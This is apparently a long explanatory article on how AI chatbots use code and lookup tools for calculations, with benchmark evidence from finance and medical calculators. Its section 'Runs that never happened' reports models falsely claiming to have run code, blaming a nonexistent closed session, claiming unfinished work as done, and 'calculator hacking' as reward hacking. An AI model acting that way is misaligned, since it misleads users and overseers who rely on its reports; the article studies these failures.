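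Wolfram's examples include several problems with these exchanges. When asked how big Mercury is, ChatGPT first got data for the wrong Mercury and had to send another query. It sometimes wrote programs that used nonexistent functions. In one session it recognised a string of letters as a DNA sequence but did not call the plugin until Wolfram typed "Use Wolfram". For a map of beef production, it got the figures from Wolfram|Alpha and then retyped them in a new program, so any copying error would have appeared on the map.

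Wolfram advises users to open the box and check what ChatGPT sent and what it received. OpenAI later discontinued plugins, and Wolfram's company moved its service to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT configured by an outside developer.

### From Code Interpreter to current assistants

OpenAI announced its own tool, Code Interpreter, together with the plugins and opened it to paying ChatGPT subscribers in July 2023. The tool let the model write Python, run it on OpenAI's computers and read the output. Users could also upload files such as spreadsheets. At first they had to select Code Interpreter from a menu, but later that year GPT-4 began to select it automatically.

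Google had added something similar to its chatbot Bard in June 2023. Google reported that, in internal tests, running code in the background made Bard about 30% more accurate on calculation problems. It also warned that Bard might not write any code, write the wrong code, or run code without including it in its reply. In October 2024, Anthropic released a tool that let Claude run JavaScript code, and in 2025 it offered developers a Python version.

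Since then, code execution has become one tool among several. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could run Python partway through its working and continue from the result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system with a web browser and a terminal, a text window for running programs, which it could use to analyse data and make spreadsheets. (A system card is a report that a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

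GPT-5 added a router in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, taking into account the question's complexity and need for tools. OpenAI kept training it on signals such as users switching models and measured correctness. The chosen model still had to decide whether to run code, whereas the router in AI21's design sent sums to a calculator.

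By 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had assistants that could write and run programs, so a user who enters a long multiplication may get an exact result without asking for code. But the same model can have different tools depending on where it is used. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, while many requests from developers' own software do not use it. Code execution also depends on the settings, so users cannot tell from a model's name alone whether a program did the arithmetic.

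### Ten numbers with a mean of 20

An example from 2023 shows how much code could change an answer. A user asked ChatGPT for ten random numbers with a mean of 20, which must therefore add up to 200. ChatGPT gave 17, 25, 22, 18, 19, 21, 15, 23, 20 and 24. Below the list, it wrote out a check that gave a total of 200 and a mean of 20, but the numbers add up to 204.

When the user pointed this out, ChatGPT lowered one number by 1 and raised another by 1, which left the total unchanged. In its new check, it correctly gave the total as 204 but divided it by ten to get 20. A third list added up to 205, but ChatGPT again gave the total as 200.

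The user then asked only for the sum of the third list, and ChatGPT correctly answered 205 and gave the mean as 20.5. It could evidently add ten short numbers. Its earlier checks probably failed because the conversation already called for a mean of 20, which made "200" and "20" likely continuations whatever the list contained. When the user asked once more for a suitable list, ChatGPT produced another that added up to 205 and wrote that 205 divided by ten is 20.

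Some months later, GPT-4 could run code, and it answered the same request with 0, 3, 3, 39, 9, 19, 21, 36, 23 and 47, which do add up to 200. Its program drew nine random whole numbers from 0 to 39 and calculated the tenth as 200 minus their sum, so the mean had to be right.

The program was still a slightly odd answer to the request. The tenth number only makes up the difference, and here it fell outside the range of the other nine. With different random draws, it would be negative nearly a quarter of the time. The program also started the random number generator from a fixed point, so anyone who ran it again would get the same ten numbers. The model chose this method, and the interpreter ran the code exactly as written.

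The first conversation was probably with GPT-3.5, which could not run code, and the second was with GPT-4 running Python. Either the change of model or the use of Python might have produced a correct list, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 itself fixed the arithmetic.

Separating the effect of the newer model from the effect of code requires testing both models with and without code. In tests without tools, GPT-4 was better than ChatGPT at sums of ordinary length, but both got every product wrong in the hardest multiplication group. In late 2023, a user who tried short sums would therefore have seen an improvement that needed no code, and one who multiplied five-digit numbers would probably have seen the effect of Python, but both could have formed the same impression of GPT-4.

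If a product's interface shows the program and its output, the user can see that code ran in that conversation and can run it again elsewhere. When no program is shown, the user can't tell from a correct answer how the model got it. Companies also change their products without changing the name. The GPT-5 card, for example, says that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures published at launch.

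### The same model with and without code

In a February 2026 study of long addition, Bie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 10,000 sums with and without code execution, a comparison that users could not make in 2023.

With code execution, Gemini was the only one of the seven systems tested whose accuracy did not drop markedly as length increased. It usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum. The model was the same in both tests, so the better results came from being able to run code.

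The remaining errors came from skipped calls and miscopied results. The prompt asked for just the answer, which may have made Gemini more likely to reply without running code.

The model can miscopy a result because the interpreter's output comes back to it as text. To report a hundred-digit sum, it has to generate all those digits again, token by token, and one error makes the answer wrong. A reply with the right digits could also fail in principle, because the marking ignored commas but counted "1 234" as wrong when the answer was 1234.

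Developers can prevent a model from miscopying a result by having software put the output directly into the reply or show it alongside, as the "Used Wolfram" box did. Skipped calls are harder to prevent because they produce no output to display.

### Needless and missing calls

A program could run for every question, but this would be slow and expensive, and most questions don't need one. Suppose a model is right with probability *p* on its own and *q* with a tool, a wrong answer costs the user *L*, and a call costs *c*. The call is worth making if

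(*q* − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

For 12 + 7, the model is practically as accurate without the tool as with it, so a call is a waste. If a tool raises accuracy from 99% to 99.9% and a call costs a tenth of a cent, the call is worth making whenever a mistake would cost more than about 11 cents. The decision is difficult because the model is not given its probability of answering a particular question correctly without the tool.

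*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision in 18 test environments. Six involve calculation, such as arithmetic, statistics and prime numbers. Six depend on knowledge, from the capital of France to the dates of invented events. Six require following a procedure, such as tracing what a program does or finding a free slot among ten meetings. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. Without tools, most models can do the easy tasks and almost none can do the hard ones.

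The researchers tested six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Without special instructions, the models called tools too often. On 750 easy tasks, the smallest Qwen3 model made 864 calls and the largest Llama model made 1,482, nearly two per task.

Telling the models to hold back on calls reduced unnecessary calls, but also necessary ones. The table shows the average change from the ordinary prompt.

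| Method | Calls per task | Accuracy, all tasks (points) | Accuracy, hard tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 | −11.1 |
| "Use sparingly", after reasoning about the need | −1.00 | −19.7 | −29.3 |
| "Do not use any tools" | −0.71 | −28.7 | −41.4 |
| Probe&Prefill | −0.48 | −1.7 | −0.8 |

Even when told to use no tools, the models made on average roughly one call for every two tasks. Individual models differed widely. The largest Llama model made many fewer calls when told to use tools "sparingly", with almost no loss of accuracy.

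When the models were asked to reason about whether they needed a tool, the two Llama models wrote that they would call one but did not produce a valid call, so no calculation ran. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the smaller model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the larger one.

Probe&Prefill, the method in the last row, relies on measuring the model's internal activity. Sun and colleagues first made each model answer without tools and recorded which tasks it failed. They then trained a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, to predict those failures from the model's activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything. They trained the probe on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 new ones.

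The probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a probe rates a task the model fails unaided as more in need of a tool than a task it solves. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

To use this, the researchers started the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, depending on the probe's output. Tool calls fell by 38% on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. The sentence only partly changed the Llama models' behavior, so the researchers had to force the format of the reply to get the full effect.

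Sun and colleagues conclude that the models already know when they need a tool and fail to act on it. The results do show that the activations contain useful information about this and that the models' ordinary output made poor use of it. But "know" may be too strong, because a probe could score well by detecting features of the question, such as very long numbers or the type of task. Two findings weaken this objection. The probes still scored at least 0.83 among tasks of the same difficulty level, and they transferred to unseen environments of the same general kind as those in their training.

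None of these models is a current commercial assistant, and a company can train its own model on when to call a tool. The study is therefore better evidence of why that decision is hard than of how often ChatGPT or Gemini gets it wrong in 2026.

### Runs that never happened

A model may also write that it ran code when it did not. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research group, published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model still often wrote that it had run Python. In one conversation it wrote that it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer.

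In another, a user asked for a large prime number, and o3 claimed to have generated and tested one with a program. When the user found that the number was divisible by 3, o3 blamed a copying mistake and said the real prime was lost because it had closed the Python session, though there had been no session. Transluce went looking for such cases, so they do not show how common the behaviour was in ordinary use. The released o3 could run Python in ChatGPT.

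In 2023, GPT-4 wrote that it was "using a calculator" when it had none. Such phrases are common in text by people who do have calculators, so basic training on that text could be enough to produce them. Later training can make the problem worse. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, models may learn to be overconfident or to trick an imperfect grader, because attempts that succeed this way earn a high reward. Transluce suggested another cause, specific to reasoning models. OpenAI removed o3's hidden reasoning from the conversation after each reply, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, o3 no longer had that record and had to produce a plausible explanation without it.

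It is often hard to tell such a claim from an ordinary mistake. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, for the output of a program and insisted that it follow the algorithm exactly as written. They report that on difficult requests like this, the model's reasoning frequently shows what they consider intentional deception. A model that didn't show its reasoning would leave much less evidence either way.

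A false claim of execution is worse for the reader than a plain guess, even if the number is the same. Readers who know that a model did a long multiplication unaided have a reason to check it, and a claim that Python produced the result removes that reason. Suppose that real runs are right 99% of the time and unaided answers 40% of the time. A reader who believes a false claim will trust an answer as if it had a 99% chance of being right, when it has a 40% chance. A reader who runs the same code and gets a different result may waste time looking for a fault in their own computer. False claims also make true ones less informative, because readers can't tell them apart from the text.

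To discourage invented tool results, OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting that. In one test, the researchers disabled the web browsing tool or made it return errors. They classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5's. The test used a browser rather than Python, but the failure is similar because the model attributes a result to a tool that did not supply it.

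OpenAI also used a second model to check the reasoning behind responses in a large set of typical conversations. The second model flagged deception of any kind in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In a validation set, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags could be lower in ordinary traffic if deception is rarer there.

The most detailed later figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour occurred in ChatGPT. They used about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and January 2026, and about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. They also had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in old GPT-5.2 conversations, to see whether this predicted its behaviour after release.

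| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4, replayed conversations | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating tool output or inventing tool-backed results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while presenting it as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

False statements about tools more than tripled, to about one reply in 480. Most of the increase cannot be due to a change in what users asked, because GPT-5.4 had nearly the same rate when it continued the old conversations. So GPT-5.4 was worse at describing its tool use accurately, even though GPT-5 had improved on o3 in OpenAI's earlier tests. These figures cover every tool, including web search, so the rate for code alone could be higher or lower.

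The second row shows the reverse of what Transluce found. Here the model does run the calculation, but it doesn't do the search it appears to do. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, earning a reward in training without doing what the reward was for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, which also had the highest rate according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as using a calculator tool "to Avoid Citations". The arithmetic may well be right, but a reader would wrongly believe the model had looked something up.

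The replayed conversations predicted a rate for this behaviour that was about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, which matter most when tools are involved. OpenAI has kept testing for related problems. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test with a broken search tool, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on "blocker deception".

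These rates are better evidence than collections of screenshots because the researchers drew the conversations at random instead of picking out failures. However, the rates depend on another model's judgement of each reply. They are also calculated over all replies, including the many that involve no tools. If one reply in ten involved a tool, GPT-5.4's rate among those would be about 2%. The researchers left out business accounts, developers' software and every conversation with an attached file, so the figures do not cover people who upload a spreadsheet and ask for the totals.

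## Tests of what a program cannot supply: formulas, input figures and prices

When a model hands a calculation to code, the interpreter guarantees only that the result follows from the formula and the numbers in the program. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what 37 items from a shop will cost, and the model recalls a price of $19.99. It writes this program:

```
price = 19.99
quantity = 37
total = price * quantity
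```

The total is $739.63, which is right for that price. But if the shop charges $24.99, the order costs $924.63, and the answer is $185 too low. Running the program again, or checking the sum on a calculator, gives the same wrong total.

### The parts of a delegated answer

Four things have to go right. The model has to call the tool, write the right formula, put the right figures into it, and copy the result correctly into its reply. If each probability below assumes that the earlier steps went well, the chance that all four succeed is

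*P*(right) = *P*(call) × *P*(formula) × *P*(inputs) × *P*(copy).

With made-up values of 98%, 95%, 85% and 99%, this comes to about 78%. If the same model did the arithmetic itself and got it right 60% of the time, its chance of a correct answer would be 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60, or about 48%, so the tool helps a great deal. But perfect calling and copying would raise the 78% only to 81%, while perfect inputs would raise it to 92%.

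The product is slightly too low, because a model that skips the call may still do the sum correctly, and two mistakes occasionally cancel. The term for the inputs can also cover several numbers. If a formula needs six figures and each is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all six are right only about 83% of the time.

On long sums, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in the first term when it skipped the call and in the last term when it miscopied the result. Jurassic-X's trouble with numbers written as words belongs to the third term.

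### Wrong figures from company accounts

Questions about company accounts test whether a model chooses the right input figures and the right formula. To find how much sales grew from 2018 to 2019, a program subtracts the 2018 figure from the 2019 figure and divides by the 2018 figure. Suppose sales were 80 million in 2017, 100 million in 2018 and 120 million in 2019. The right answer is 20%. If the model uses the 2017 figure in place of the 2018 figure, the program gives 50%. If it uses the right figures but divides by the later one, the program gives 16.7%.

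Chen and colleagues examined 198 numerical questions from TATQA, one of their three financial datasets, where Codex used Python and its answer was marked wrong. The program had wrong values in 47% of cases, wrong logic in 33%, and both in 15%. In the remaining 5%, the researchers thought Codex's answer was correct.

Wrong values played a part in 62% of the failures and wrong logic in 48%. Codex didn't have to remember any of these values, because each prompt included the relevant table and text from the company's report. The sample is small and the model is old, but the result is good evidence that having the right document is not enough to ensure that a model uses the right values.

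### Formulas from memory: medical calculators

In most questions about accounts, the formula is simple and the figures are hard to pick out. Medicine has many formulas that are harder to remember. Doctors estimate how well a man's kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine with the Cockcroft–Gault formula,

(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine),

with the weight in kilograms and the blood creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. For a man of 87 who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4, the result is 25.2 millilitres a minute. There is also a rule about which weight to use. This man's ideal weight for his height is 59.6 kg, but because he weighs less than that, his actual weight is the right one. A program that used the ideal weight would return 31.3, with no error message.

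This case comes from *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a test of 1,047 questions covering 55 calculators. Each question includes a patient's notes. Some calculators are equations, and others are scores that add up points for risk factors. For most equations, an answer within 5% of the official one counted as correct, while scores and dates had to match exactly.

The models had no tools. GPT-3.5 got 23.7% right when it wrote out its working, and 34.9% when the prompt also contained a solved example for the same calculator. GPT-4 got 37.9% and 50.9%. Khandekar and colleagues classified every wrong answer by its first error. The table gives each kind of error as a share of all questions.

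| First error | GPT-3.5, no example | GPT-3.5, one example | GPT-4, no example | GPT-4, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula or rule | 38% | 23% | 35% | 20% |
| Figure or fact from the notes | 24% | 20% | 19% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 13% | 20% | 8% | 16% |

GPT-4 did the classifying, and was right about 89% of the 200 answers that the researchers checked by hand.

Because only the first error in each answer counted, the answers in the arithmetic row had the right formula and inputs. A perfect calculator would have fixed only these answers. It would have raised GPT-4's score from about 38% to 46% without an example in the prompt, and from 51% to about 67% with one. The gain was about twice as large with the example, which showed the model which formula to use.

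*MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) also found that formula errors caused most failures when models were given no examples. These errors fell sharply after further training on medical calculations, as one would expect if poor training coverage had caused them.

### Errors in the official answers

Some of the answers marked wrong in these tests may have been right. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the human-written Python programs behind the official answers against medical sources and found more than 20 errors. One program misspelled "liver disease" in a label, so patients with liver disease got no points for it. Another multiplied in a unit conversion where it should have divided.

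Krohn-Grimberghe then tested how much models gained from having the formula. He added the calculator's formula or scoring table to each prompt in a later version of the test, which had 1,100 questions. The score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. GLM-4.7, tested on a quarter of the questions, rose from 36.0% to 85.5%. Step-by-step instructions added almost nothing to these gains.

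Both models could run Python in all these tests, though the prompts didn't tell them to. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes ran it even before it had the formulas, which would explain why it started so far ahead of the newer model. If so, it still scored 30 points lower with access to exact arithmetic alone than it did once it also had the formulas.

Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 points of the test's difficulty to remembering formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic, and 3 to 5 to finding the right figures in the notes. The first estimate probably includes more than memory, because the added text described the benchmark's own version of each calculator, so the model no longer had to choose among several versions. The estimate for the notes relies on a much stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, which had search and other tools. It solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still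 got wrong when given the formula and instructions. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 19 of the other 58 to faults in the test and 10 to ambiguity.

### Python with the formula, and without it

*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, September 2026) separates the value of running code from the value of having the right formula and figures. The study used the same 1,100 questions and two open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In two of the tests, the prompt contained the formula, the correct input figures and the patient's full notes. The model did the arithmetic itself in one of these tests and wrote a Python program for an interpreter to run in the other. In another test, the model had only the question and the notes, so it had to recall the formula, find the figures and write the program.

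| Correct answers | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and inputs supplied, own arithmetic | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Formula and inputs supplied, Python | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Neither supplied, Python | 28.0% | 44.7% |

Python raised the larger model's score by 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 14.6). It raised the smaller model's score by 3.3 points (−3.5 to 10.4), which could be due to chance. The intervals are wide because each calculator supplied 20 of the questions, and a model that misreads a calculator's formula tends to get all 20 wrong. The 1,100 questions therefore provide much less evidence than 1,100 independent questions would.

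Faulty programs help explain the smaller model's result. It gave fewer wrong answers with Python than with its own arithmetic (18.0% against 28.0%), but its program produced no valid answer on another 6.7% of attempts, compared with 0.7% for the larger model. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because among two other small models, Phi-3.5-mini scored 4 points higher with Python and Mistral-7B scored nearly 8 points lower.

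Both Qwen models scored about 46 points lower without the formula and the inputs, a drop several times their gain from Python. The study removed the two together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The mistakes included using the wrong body weight in the Cockcroft–Gault formula, adding potassium to a formula that should not contain it, and entering a patient's heart rate as the breathing rate.

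Ocampo Osorio and colleagues also tested 22 calculators that people had already written in Python. With correct inputs, these got all 440 of their questions right, and they still scored about 97% when the models had to find the inputs. On the same questions, with everything supplied, the larger model's own programs scored 98.6% and the smaller model's 84.2%. A program that somebody has already checked is therefore safer where one exists. But the prewritten set did not cover the other 33 calculators, for which a model can at least try to write a program.

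The researchers checked the 55 formula texts they had prepared for the prompts and found 28 wrong or incomplete, including 10 that could not reproduce the official answer. After they corrected the texts and reran the tests, the errors they sampled came mainly from invented unit conversions and from reading the wrong row of a scoring table.

### Looking up the formula

If a model doesn't reliably remember a formula, it can search for it. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches medical websites once for each calculator's formula and turns the results into a precise description. GPT-5.5 then writes a Python program from the description, and the system tests it on eight solved cases. If the program fails any of them, GPT-5.5 gets the expected and actual results and can revise the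 program up to four times.

Given correct inputs, the finished programs answered 94.9% of the 1,100 test questions correctly. Programs that GPT-5.5 wrote without looking anything up or making repairs answered 74.5% correctly. The lookup and the repairs together produced the 20-point gain, but the study did not test them separately. The eight solved cases came from the benchmark's own training set, so the repairs may partly have fitted the programs to its rounding and answer formats.

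In the full system, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, extracted the inputs from each patient's notes. It got 97.5% of the inputs right, but only 86.7% of the system's final answers were right. The calculators need about six inputs on average, and one wrong input can make the answer wrong. If the mistakes were independent and evenly spread, about 14% of the questions, or more than 150, would have at least one wrong input. Zhong and colleagues traced only 80 wrong answers to the inputs, so the mistakes must have clustered in difficult notes or sometimes made no difference to the result.

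One of the 80 involved the HEART score, which estimates the risk from chest pain. The patient had diabetes and high blood pressure and was taking the cholesterol-lowering drug atorvastatin. A doctor would infer high cholesterol, but Qwen3-8B entered it as absent. The program therefore counted two risk factors instead of three and gave a score of 4 instead of 5.

According to the researchers, the other 66 wrong answers came from programs that had received the right inputs. But the same programs failed on only 56 questions when given the official inputs. Perhaps the counts differ because Qwen3-8B wrote some correct inputs in a form the programs could not handle.

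### Mistakes in the code itself

One of these errors was a common programming mistake. To convert a dose of one steroid into another, the program checked whether the drug's name contained "cortisone" before it checked for "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug. It converted 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone to 4.89 mg of dexamethasone, while the official answer was 6.029 mg. The eight trial cases had not exposed the mistake.

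The official answer also seems to be slightly off. By the usual equivalence, 20 mg of hydrocortisone corresponds to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, which gives an answer of 6.11 mg. Rounding the conversion factor from 0.0375 to 0.037 gives the benchmark's figure instead, and Krohn-Grimberghe's list of errors includes premature rounding in this calculator.

Some faulty programs crash instead of returning a wrong number. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, programs written by Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus crashed on 21 questions, those by GPT-5.3-Codex crashed on 4, and those by GPT-5.5 never crashed. A crash is much less harmful than a wrong dose, because it is obvious and the model can try again.

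Some programs crash because the model invented a package. A package is ready-made code that a program loads by name, such as the algebra library SymPy. A model can write a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist, for the same reason that it can write a plausible price. The interpreter then stops with an error, which is usually harmless. The invented name becomes dangerous if an attacker publishes malicious code under it, and attackers can choose names that models often invent.

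The medical studies and Program of Thoughts largely avoided this problem. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues let programs load only standard modules for mathematics, dates and times, Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to use no outside code, and Chen and colleagues blocked everything except a fixed list. A programmer who asks for a program to run elsewhere doesn't have these safeguards.

Models should also invent or misuse functions more often in programming languages that are rare in their training data. Python is extremely common in public code, so most of its functions appear many times in that data. Wolfram Language is far less common, which may be why ChatGPT wrote nonexistent functions for the Wolfram plugin. However, the evidence for this comes from only a few sessions with one model.

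### How often models guess

A program gives no error message when it starts with an invented price. The user's best protection is a model that admits it doesn't have the figure, but Kalai and colleagues pointed out that ordinary tests reward guessing.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the test's 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for declining to answer. The company also reports a *hallucination rate*, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

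The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. The share of its answers that are false is a different figure, which in this example is 10 out of 70, or 14%.

The rates vary widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows what three of these rates mean for 100 questions, with rounded figures calculated from the published rates and scores.

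| Model | Rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |

When Argon answers, it is wrong about 4% of the time, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Argon declines half the questions, and Claude answers 17 more questions correctly. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. For a price going into an order, declining is usually better, because the user can then look the price up.

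Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The rate for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%. Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, which puts it above Claude Opus 5.5's 65%, so at most about a fifth of all its replies can have been wrong.

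The rates have fallen with some new models and risen with others. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more often than Argon.

These questions cover facts of all kinds and test what a model has stored, so the rates don't measure how often it would invent a price in a chat with web search on. The rates show that when some of the best models of 2026 lack a fact, they still answer wrongly about as often as they decline, or more often. Running code can't change this, because the model guesses the figure before the code calculates with it.

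### Looking up the price

A model can delegate looking up a figure as well as calculating with it. It requests the figure from a search engine, a database or a live price feed, and puts the answer into its program. In the example of the 37 items, a successful lookup would replace 19.99 with 24.99, and the same three lines of code would give the right total of $924.63.

The three kinds of source leave different amounts of work to the model. A search engine returns web pages, so the model has to choose a page and find the price on it. A shop's database returns the price of a product if the request identifies the product exactly. A live feed, such as one for share prices, supplies the latest figure and the time it was recorded, but covers only certain items. Software can also put a figure from a database or feed straight into the program, so the model doesn't have to retype it.

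To get a price from a lookup instead of from memory, a model has to start the lookup, find the right entry and read it correctly. If those steps had made-up success rates of 95%, 93% and 96%, the program would receive the right price about 85% of the time. That is far better than guessing a typical price, but much less reliable than the multiplication that follows.

A model that guesses readily may never turn to a tool for information it lacks. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on the test, suggests that models with low hallucination rates may be particularly suitable for work with tools, even if they know less, because they can pass the questions they can't answer to a tool. It gives Claude 4.5 Haiku as an example. The suggestion is reasonable, but the test did not measure how well models use tools.

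Finding the right entry also takes some knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of "MCP", which in software usually stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead will get useless results. Similarly, a search for a kettle can return the price of an older version or a different size. The Bing chatbot made a similar mistake when it described the wrong version of a vacuum cleaner.

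A model can take the wrong figure even from the right document. In the TATQA questions, the prompt already contained the correct document, as if a search had succeeded every time, but wrong values were still the most common problem. Bing gave wrong figures for Gap when summarising the company's own report. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* also mentions financial summaries that were seriously wrong because the system miscopied entries from earnings reports or added them up incorrectly, but does not describe the cases.

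Dates are a common source of error. A page from last year may show a price of $19.99 that was correct then but is now out of date. The medical tests have a similar problem, because a patient's notes often describe several hospital visits. Krohn-Grimberghe found that models sometimes took a blood test from the wrong visit. They then put a real value into the right formula and got a result that did not apply to the day in question.

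Mistaken units also cause errors. If $24.99 is the price of a pack of four, then 37 items require ten packs and cost $249.90. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found that models sometimes invented unit conversions even when the prompt supplied the inputs, and they expect more such errors outside the United States, where many laboratories report results in different units. A program can mistake currencies in the same way. If each item costs 24.99 euros and a euro is worth $1.10, the 37 items cost $1,017.09. A program that multiplies 24.99 by 37 and puts a dollar sign in front gives a figure about 9% too low.

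Zhong and colleagues' results are encouraging for lookup in general, but a price is harder to look up than a medical formula. Their system found each formula once, tested the program on cases with known answers, and stored it for later patients. A stored price may be out of date by the next day, and there are no cases with known answers to test it against. The best available check is for the reply to include the price used, its source and the date, so the user can compare it with the shop's page.

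### Are common formulas covered well enough?

One objection is that these tests exaggerate the problem. Most people want percentages, areas, averages and loan payments, and the formulas for these are on many web pages. If models have learned these formulas well, running the code should solve nearly all the problems that matter in practice.

For school mathematics, the objection is largely right. GPT-4 with Python already solved nearly all the GSM8K word problems, so it can rarely have used a wrong formula.

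But even formulas that are well known in medicine can cause mistakes. Khandekar and colleagues took all 55 of their calculators from the "popular" list on MDCalc, a website that many doctors use. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without looking anything up, about a quarter of the answers were wrong, though some of these errors probably came from the benchmark's own conventions.

One reason is that popular formulas change. Doctors have long estimated LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by taking total cholesterol and subtracting HDL cholesterol and a fifth of the triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood. One patient in MedCalc-Bench had values of 215, 10 and 385. The formula gives 215 − 10 − 77 = 128, but GPT-4 wrote 142, a pure calculation error that Python would have fixed. But Ocampo Osorio and colleagues list this formula among those that newer ones have replaced in routine use. The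 newer Sampson equation gives about 134 for the same patient.

Training data that covers both the older and newer formulas well doesn't help a model choose between them, and may even favour the older one, which has had decades to appear in textbooks and on websites. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues reviewed the 55 calculators and had concerns about the version, use or coefficients of 16. Current guidelines had replaced four of these, but the benchmark still counted the old result as correct.

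Newer models seem to be getting better at this. Krohn-Grimberghe's survey of earlier results lists 61.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, and Zhong and colleagues cite 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with Python. The later test used a version of the questions with more of the official answers corrected, so the models may account for only part of the improvement.

Better knowledge of formulas doesn't correct wrong input figures. Price times quantity is one of the most familiar formulas, but a model that writes it correctly every time will still give the wrong total for 37 items if it uses an outdated price.
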